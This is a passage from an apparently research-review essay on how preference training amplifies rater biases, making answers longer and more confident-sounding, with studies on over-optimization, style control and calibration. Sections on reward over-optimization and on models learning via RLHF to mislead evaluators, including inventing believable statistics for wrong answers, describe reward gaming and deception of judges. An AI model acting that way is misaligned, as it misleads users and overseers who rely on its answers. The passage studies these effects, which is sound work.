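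Gardner explains that the covariance in the Price equation equals a slope multiplied by the trait's variance. Here the slope is 0.005 and the variance is 60², or 3,600, so each unit of β lengthens the average answer by 0.005 × 3,600 = 18 tokens. If answer lengths follow a bell curve, the standard deviation stays at 60 however large β gets, so there are always longer answers to favor and each further unit of β adds another 18 tokens. The average is 218 tokens at β = 1 and 290 at β = 5.

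Now imagine judges who like answers of about 260 tokens and mark down anything shorter or longer:

reward = −(length − 260)² / 7200

For these judges, a 260-token answer beats a 200-token answer 62% of the time, but a 320-token answer does no better than a 200-token one. Reweighting the same bell curve gives

average length = (200 + 260β) / (1 + β)

which is 230 at β = 1 and 250 at β = 5. It approaches 260 but never passes it. The lengths also bunch together, with a standard deviation of 42 at β = 1 and 24 at β = 5.

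| β | Average length if reward rises 0.005 per token | Average length if reward peaks at 260 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 218 | 230 |
| 5 | 290 | 250 |
| 10 | 380 | 255 |

The judges with a limit lengthen the answers faster at first, because they more strongly prefer a 260-token answer to a 200-token one. A test on the starting model's answers could therefore make these judges seem more worrying. To tell which preference will lead to escalation, we need to know how judges rate answers much longer than the model usually gives.

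In breeding, a standard that asks for a "short" muzzle resembles the steadily rising reward, while a standard with a minimum length would give the best score to a specific length. The argument doesn't depend on the bell curve. *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations* gives formulas for the selection differential and the response under any rule for choosing parents, including rules that favor intermediate animals.

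### Many small rounds

Developers often train in rounds, as Meta did with Llama 2. If each round starts from the latest model and uses the same reward, the weights multiply. After two rounds an answer's weight is

e^(β × reward) × e^(β × reward) = e^(2β × reward)

and after k rounds it is e^(kβ × reward). So k rounds at pressure β have the same effect as one round at kβ. Ten cautious rounds at β = 1 raise the share of compliments to 94%. They raise the average length to 380 tokens if the reward keeps rising, but only to 255 if it peaks at 260.

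The changes add up over successive rounds if each round penalizes distance from the latest model. If each round instead penalizes distance from the original model, with the same reward and the same penalty weight β, every round has the same best solution, so further rounds change nothing.

The reward may change between rounds because raters see new answers. Raters who get used to longer answers might come to prefer still longer ones, as a show judge might come to see ever-shorter muzzles as normal. A preference that keeps moving ahead of the average has much the same effect as a reward that keeps rising.

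### When the reward model is wrong beyond its data

These results depend on two idealized assumptions. Shapira and colleagues first assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, which lets them connect judges' choices to the reward. They then assume that training finds the exact best solution for that reward. Real training usually stops short of that, and it adjusts parameters that affect answers to many prompts at once, so a habit that earns a high score on one prompt may spread to others. Best-of-N involves no further training, so it needs only the first assumption. Limited data violates that assumption and can cause escalation even when judges have a clear limit.

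Suppose the judges who like 260 tokens compare answers that are nearly all shorter than that. Within this range, they like longer answers better. A simple reward model that gives length a single weight, matched to the judges' preferences around 200 tokens, would add about 0.0167 to the reward for every extra token, without limit. Training on it lengthens the average answer by 60 tokens for each unit of β.

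At β = 1 the answers average 260 tokens, and their average score by the judges' formula has improved from −1 to −0.5. At β = 2 they average 320 tokens, and the judges' score is back at −1. At β = 5 they average 500 tokens, and the judges' score has fallen to −8.5, even though the reward model's score has risen throughout.

This rise and fall is called reward over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically at OpenAI. Human judgments were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimized language models against the smaller models. As optimization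 continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model. For best-of-N they found

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the b term used the logarithm of d instead. They chose the best-of-N formula after looking at values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Our length example happens to follow the same curve. The judges' score improves by d × (1.41 − d), which peaks when the average answer is 260 tokens long.

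Gao and colleagues considered several ways in which a reward model can mislead training. The simplest is random noise. If the reward is true quality plus independent noise, then under simple assumptions only part of any gain in reward is a gain in quality:

proportion that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

This has the same form as heritability, with quality in place of genes and noise in place of the environment. If quality and noise have equal variance, half the gain is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't make quality fall.

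For quality to fall, something else must go wrong, and Gao and colleagues mainly suspected extrapolation. They suggested, for example, that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They reported seeing this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

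### What the penalty can and can't do

The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much training can exaggerate a preference, but it restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty worked like stopping the training earlier. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty didn't improve it at the same distance. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert writes in his textbook that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given distance, though training may take longer. Gao and colleagues' direct measurements give some reason to doubt this, but they come from one set of models and settings.

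A more direct remedy is to ask judges about the new answers. In the length example, judges who saw 320-token answers would start choosing the shorter ones, and a reward model trained on those choices would push the average length back down. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a given distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that every round behaves like the first. Asking judges again also helps little if they always prefer the longer answer.

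Lambert describes a 2022 experiment on over-optimization in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each part. They then trained a language model against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in its score from that reward model no longer carried over to its score from the other. Over-optimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges the outputs. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

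Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the starting model, the greatest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Letting the model move further brings real gains at first. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because logarithms grow slowly, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

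Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to choose between answers in up to 300,000 pairs, with prompts from Arena, and trained much smaller reward models on those choices. The best gain closely followed √log M, both with best-of-N and with the exponential weights used in this section. This held even when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slow growth.

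Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used a model judge and treated its score as true quality. Their experiments can show whether a reward model exaggerates the judge's preferences, but not whether those preferences were already excessive. If the judge gave needlessly long answers higher scores, longer answers would count as better.

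## Do judges reward long answers, and does training make answers longer?

Judges tend to choose longer answers, and in most published experiments preference training made answers longer, sometimes twice as long. It is harder to show that the extra length is unwanted, because a longer answer often contains more information.

### How style control works

A model that writes long answers may rank highly on a leaderboard because voters like length or because the model is good. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a way to separate the two in 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena. The method, style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

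log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + g × length difference + …

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A single regression finds the models' scores and the weight g together. The difference in length is relative:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The length difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens is therefore only 0.02, while the difference between answers of 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33. LMSYS added similar terms for the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases, and rescaled all four features so that their weights could be compared.

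| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer should beat an answer from an equally strong model 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists should win 51% of the time. With all four controls applied, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

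When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists more than tripled. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so the weight on formatting included some of the effect of length. The weight on length may likewise include the effect of something else. LMSYS mentioned step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with extra terms for emojis and tone. The weight on length was almost the same, at 0.238, and the formatting weights were again small. Arena does not seem to have published newer weights. *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate and much smaller project, collected 795 votes, mainly on ten models. In its results, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger weights than length (0.17), and headers had no effect. With so few votes, that order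 could easily change, but the result is a reason not to assume that length always has the largest weight.

### What the votes leave open

The data company Scale AI runs a leaderboard inside its chat application. The application occasionally offers users a second answer from another model, without naming either model, and asks which they prefer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that when one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer answer won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%. (The other 13% were presumably ties, which users could also choose.) These are raw win rates, not adjusted for which model wrote the answer.

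Scale AI then fitted a regression like the one at Arena. Longer answers and richer formatting still won more often, and adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. But slower answers also won more often. Scale AI suggested that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, and acknowledged that some factor missing from the regression could also explain the result. Few people would want to wait longer for the same answer, so a feature can evidently predict wins without voters liking it, and length could be such a feature.

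In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) used about 98,000 usable votes from Arena to test how well eleven features of style, such as word count, bold text and sentence length, could predict the winner without using the meaning of the text. Given a randomly chosen win and loss, his model ranked the win higher 66% of the time. Word count was the best predictor, but its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when he kept only contests between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the raw advantage of long answers therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more. Voters also sometimes prefer the shorter or less heavily formatted answer, often enough that *BiasReducer* (2026) could build a test for reward models from such Arena votes.

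Style control gives each model its own score, so it accounts for some models being better than others. It doesn't account for differences in quality among one model's answers. The same model might write 400 tokens on a subject it handles well and 100 on one it handles less well, and voters who prefer the longer answer may be responding to its substance.

### Model judges

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, beat its own standard answers 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% of the time when asked for detail.

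Dubois and colleagues then corrected the benchmark with a regression much like style control. It predicts the judge's choice from the two models, the difference in length between their answers and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After this correction, the same concise and detailed answers scored 41.9% and 51.6%.

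The correction raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues did not correct Arena's votes for length, so if people favored length as much as GPT-4 Turbo did, correcting only the benchmark should have made the agreement worse. The closer agreement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than people did, though the improvement rests on 38 models and could be chance (p = 0.07). AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because human raters showed similar biases in the data its developers had analyzed.

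*AudioJudge* (2025) supports the idea that model judges favor long answers more than people do. It tested models that judge spoken answers, using pairs from Arena that had tied ratings but differed in length by at least five tokens. Every model judge favored the longer answer. The bias had little effect on model rankings, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the extra length did not favor particular models.

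More recent model judges still tend to favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), model judges ranked answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, and about 3 places better in conversations of six turns. The paper compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list.

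### Holding the content fixed

The obvious objection is that longer answers say more. A doctor who mentions four possible diagnoses instead of one has written a longer answer and perhaps a better one. Asking a model for detail, as Dubois and colleagues did, therefore changes the content as well as the length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to clinical questions rose from 506 to 1,905 characters when it was asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones. The scores rose too, but the answers were scored against a list of criteria, which a longer answer has more chances to meet.

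*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a model judge's preference into "desirability", which covers qualities like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does. Controlled experiments supported this division. A judge who chooses an answer for its information mass isn't necessarily making a mistake, since many people ask questions to get information.

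Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, come closer to isolating the effect of length. They wrote pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and other pairs with similar lengths but different content. When a reward model was trained on both kinds of pairs, its scores depended less on length, and a language model trained with it wrote more concise answers. Ordinary reward models therefore seem to reward length itself as well as content.

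These experiments are about reward models and model judges, so they can't establish that people favor length for its own sake. To test that, researchers could show human raters the same facts in 100 words and in 200, which would be like showing dog judges the same Pug with two different muzzles. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) gave crowd workers, experts and model judges deliberately flawed answers to rate. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is worrying, because anyone can see that an answer is short, while finding a false statement takes knowledge or research. But an answer that is too short may leave out what the user asked for, so the experiment doesn't show that raters prefer 200 words to 100 when 100 are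 enough.

### Length before and after training

Researchers had noticed for years that answers grew longer during RLHF, but mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) investigated the growth using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which answer to a technical question counted as better. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers and was told to make one better than the other. For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a language model with 7 billion parameters.

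| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 98% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 73% |

To get the last column, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. If answers of the same length score no better after training, any overall gain must come from writing longer answers. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups. This estimate is fragile because few WebGPT answers had the same length before and after training. Training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model gave more overlap in length, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain. The share was lower on Stack,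 perhaps because the starting model's answers were already near the maximum length that the experiment allowed.

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone. Answers scored higher the closer they came to a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language models simulating human raters compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The model trained only on length won 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. A model trained the normal way, with a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of preferences, had won 58%, 58% and 63%.

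A preference for longer answers among the simulated raters can explain at most part of this result. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while those from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the penalty had stopped the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so that it had to add description instead. Without the penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. So a reward for length can produce answers that model judges prefer, if something prevents the model from using the easiest ways to make them longer.

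In the table, raters' preference for long answers was weakest on WebGPT, yet answer length grew by far the most there. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the reward models. Most pairs were hard to learn from, and the models never predicted them confidently. The pairs they did learn to predict confidently were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and their confident errors usually favored the longer answer. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time, but its scores for eight answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model had turned the raters' slight preference into a strong one before the language model's training began.

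If that is right, changing the preferences should change how much answers grow. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from each dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, training then shortened the answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the simulated raters preferred them to the normally trained model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers still grew, from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, which suggests it had learned mostly to favor length. Tripling the weight of the penalty cut the trained model's average answer from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT but barely changed it on the other two datasets.

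### The same growth without a reward model

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with DPO. In Anthropic's dataset of conversations, the answers people preferred averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Such differences would be hard to notice while reading. After training on these datasets, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data.

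Park and colleagues also varied the optimization pressure, and more pressure produced longer answers, as the reweighting formula predicts. This makes the increase in length less likely to be a quirk of one training algorithm.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated RLHF on WebGPT with a different language model, whose answers grew from 198 tokens to 261. In *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning on preferences added about 297 characters, or a third, to a baseline of 879. Reward models also still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured correlations between length and reward of 0.37 and 0.27 in two reward models, though developers had trained the second to have no length bias.

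Bu and colleagues mention that in their preliminary experiments the growth did not appear with every model and dataset. Answers can also grow without anyone comparing them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they almost tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, when the reward came from a checklist. Even so, the experiments with preferences are good evidence for claim (b), because researchers measured the same model before and after training. For Stack, they also reversed the growth by changing only the preferences.

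### Where the reward levels off

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimated how the reward changes with length without assuming a straight line. They trained an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's conversations, then trained a small network to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. Below about 100 tokens, the reward rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter, and in some cases it dipped slightly for the longest answers.

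A reward like this falls between one that keeps rising with length and one that peaks at 260 tokens. Training should lengthen short answers quickly and then slow down, since going from 200 tokens to 400 adds little reward. However, the curve covers answers of only a few hundred tokens, and chatbots now often write far more. Scale AI's users still tended to prefer the longer answer when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other. The small network also didn't account for quality, so part of the steep early rise may be a fair reward for answers that said enough to be useful.

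The average curve also hides differences between questions. Zhao and colleagues' reward model agreed with people 81% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% when they had chosen the shorter one. In Bu and colleagues' version of this test, the reward model disagreed with people in 64% of the cases where they had chosen the shorter answer, which is worse than chance.

Bu and colleagues think the reason often lies in the question. Someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old probably wants some detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. They built a reward model that learns from the prompt how much length should count. They also tried two existing corrections that treat every prompt alike. One balances the data, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The other, ODIN, scores length and quality separately and keeps only the quality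 score. GPT-4o then compared each resulting model's answers with those of the normally trained model, which averaged 261 tokens.

| Model | Average tokens | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The normally trained model's answers seem somewhat too long, since they lost to the 228-token answers, but cutting them by half made them worse. The right length also depended on the question. ODIN's shorter answers won 30% to 22% on questions where length shouldn't matter much, and lost 26% to 40% where people wanted detail. Some of these differences are modest, and the four models differ in more than length.

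Two other results suggest that some of the length was unnecessary. When Zhao and colleagues removed the fitted curve from the reward and used the corrected scores for DPO, the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. The answers' win rate against the same reference answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 62% to 67%. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO and compared models whose answers were equally long. Models trained under more pressure with the penalty won nearly 20% more often on conversations, and about 15% more often on summaries, than models trained under less pressure without it. Most of the benefit of training evidently didn't depend on the extra words. In both studies the judge was known to favor long answers, so that bias can't explain why it chose the shorter or equally long ones.

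### Tests that don't depend on a judge

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) proposes a measure of excess length that is more independent than a model judge's preference for shorter answers. It uses prompts that call for brevity and counts how far each answer exceeds the shortest sufficient one. The paper also cites research in which users often preferred short answers for simple tasks. The method works best for questions such as what a country's capital is. The shortest sufficient explanation of a mortgage is much harder to determine, and someone still has to decide what counts as sufficient.

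In July 2026 Arena began checking the factual claims in a sample of the answers its visitors vote on. A system of search agents estimated the probability that each of more than 1.3 million claims from text conversations was true. About 87% were true. Across models, votes and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena warned that a long answer full of facts may win a vote while introducing errors.

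Answers in Arena's text conversations contained about five checkable claims on average. If each claim has an 87% chance of being true, and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has no errors about half the time. With ten claims, that falls to about a quarter, though the answer also contains about nine true claims instead of four. The longer answer may be better for someone researching a subject, but someone who needed only the first claim has more to read and more chances to be misled.

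## Does preference training make models sound surer than they should?

Preference training probably makes models sound surer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it makes their answers longer. Raters tend to reject hedged answers, and some reward models score the same answer higher when it states more confidence. But fewer experiments have measured confidence before and after training, and in one of the main ones, a model's confidence usually matched its accuracy better afterwards.

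### Stated confidence, wording and calibration

A model can express confidence with a number or in words. To measure the first, called stated confidence, researchers ask the model to rate its own answer, for example from 0 to 10. To study wording, they count phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the answers of nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found 76 phrases that strengthen a claim ("I'm certain") and 105 that weaken it ("maybe").

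A model can sound surer just by dropping words like "maybe", because a plain statement also sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with a phrase like "I'm sure", and just as often when it began with "The answer is". They relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time.

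Sounding sure is only a fault if the model is wrong too often. A model is well calibrated if 80% of the things it says with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = average of |stated confidence − share correct|

where larger groups count for more. Suppose a model says 90% on 60 questions and gets 75% of them right, then says 60% on another 40 and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

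A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A second measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

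### How raters respond to confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers, who were told to use Google or Wikipedia, then checked the answers for factual errors. The researchers checked a subset themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
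|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted errors twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but the crowd workers reported errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often. The cautious answers were often shorter, which helps explain why they had fewer errors but not why the crowd workers reported more. The researchers acknowledge that their own checking wasn't entirely unbiased.

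Separate raters also gave assertive answers higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. But good answers may seem more assertive, and these raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between answers.

Zhou and colleagues studied raters' choices between answers in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Plain answers did slightly better than those with weakening or strengthening phrases. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, while strengthening phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones.

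These raters are more like judges who prefer answers of 260 tokens than judges who always want a longer one. They would teach a model to drop "maybe" but not to add "undoubtedly". The model could still sound overconfident, because people take plain statements as confident.

Raters may also have rejected hedged answers because they were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave their nine models multiple-choice questions, answers with weakening phrases were right 32% of the time and those with strengthening phrases 53%. Hedged answers in the preference datasets may have been less accurate too. To test whether raters penalize hedging itself, researchers could show them the same answer with and without "I think".

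### How reward models respond

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that state higher confidence. They made two copies of an answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was one that people had rejected. The effect of length can rarely be tested this cleanly.

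When answers expressed confidence in words instead of numbers, the pattern of scores was closer to the raters' choices. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Length seems to sway automated judges more than assertive wording does. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, a different group, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive and the winning answer to sound less so, while keeping the content as similar as possible. They then counted how often a judge that had originally agreed with people changed its verdict, and did the same for length and other traits.

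Across 18 model judges and reward models, assertive wording changed a median of 21% of correct verdicts and extra length changed a median of 31%. Length had the larger effect on 15 of the 18. This comparison is rough because there is no obvious way to equate an amount of extra length with an amount of assertive wording. The effect of assertive wording also varied widely between judges. It changed 35% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts but only 6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

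### Confidence before and after training

Zhou and colleagues found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, while their preference-trained versions did the opposite. A GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF still used more phrases expressing uncertainty, which suggests that the change came from RLHF.

Leng and colleagues found a similar change in stated confidence. On a multiple-choice test, models gave a wider range of confidence ratings before preference training and mostly ratings at the top of the scale afterwards. This was true of a model trained with a reward model and of another trained with DPO.

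They also write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests, probably because accuracy rose more than confidence did. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, training raised Llama's average confidence in all 12 tests, but never by more than 2.3 percentage points. It had little room to rise because it was already at least 86%. For Mistral 7B, the changes in calibration error were small and went in both directions.

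None of the prompts in this training asked the model to state its confidence, so the reward model had no high confidence scores to reward. In another run, Leng and colleagues added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table compares the two runs on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In both tests, the model reasoned before answering.

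| Test | Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Before preference training | 55% | 0.44 | 99% |
| GSM8K | After ordinary training | 74% | 0.26 | 100% |
| GSM8K | After training that asked for confidence | 74% | 0.26 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | Before preference training | 42% | 0.44 | 86% |
| TruthfulQA | After ordinary training | 41% | 0.47 | 88% |
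| TruthfulQA | After training that asked for confidence | 41% | 0.55 | 96% |

After the training that asked for confidence, the model's estimated average confidence was at least 96% in all 12 tests. When the model answered without reasoning first, its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets, so its confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Leng and colleagues then kept the same prompts but corrected the reward model, training it to reward high confidence on winning answers and low confidence on losing ones. The calibration error of direct answers was lower than with the uncorrected reward model on all six datasets. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, it was 0.12 instead of 0.22.

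This is the best evidence for claim (b), because only the reward model changed. The case is somewhat artificial, though, since people rarely ask a chatbot to rate its confidence out of ten.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had the evaluators judge the model's answers from before and after training.

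| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. On the stories, they got better at defending wrong answers by contradicting themselves less and inventing more believable evidence, including statistics. The programming result isn't really about preference judging, because the reward there came from passing each program's two easiest tests.

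*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the earlier paper's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o, the shortened story had too little information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it.

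Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they cut the stories again. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers.

The original experiment therefore provides little evidence about training in which the right answer is available. It is more informative about cases where the model can't find the answer and the judge can't check it. In those cases, training can raise the score only by making answers more convincing. A rater with three minutes to judge a long document may be in much the same position as that reward model.

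### What overconfidence costs the user

Unlike length, confidence has a fairly clear standard for how much is too much, at least for questions with known answers. Zhou and colleagues used a game to test the effect of overconfidence. Participants saw questions about capital cities and answers from an assistant called Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer instead.

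For one group of 25, Marvin sounded confident only when it was right, and participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. For another 25, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They were correct in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the next 30, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. For a third group, Marvin hedged on five right answers. They were correct only 66% of the time at first, but 98% in the later rounds. At least in this game, people recovered more easily from too much hedging than from too much confidence.

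### Forecasts by newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They described 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. These should add up to 100%. Their score, called skew, is equivalent to

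skew = probability of success + probability of failure − 100

Fourteen of the models had a positive skew, from 4 to 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews of 5 and 8 points.

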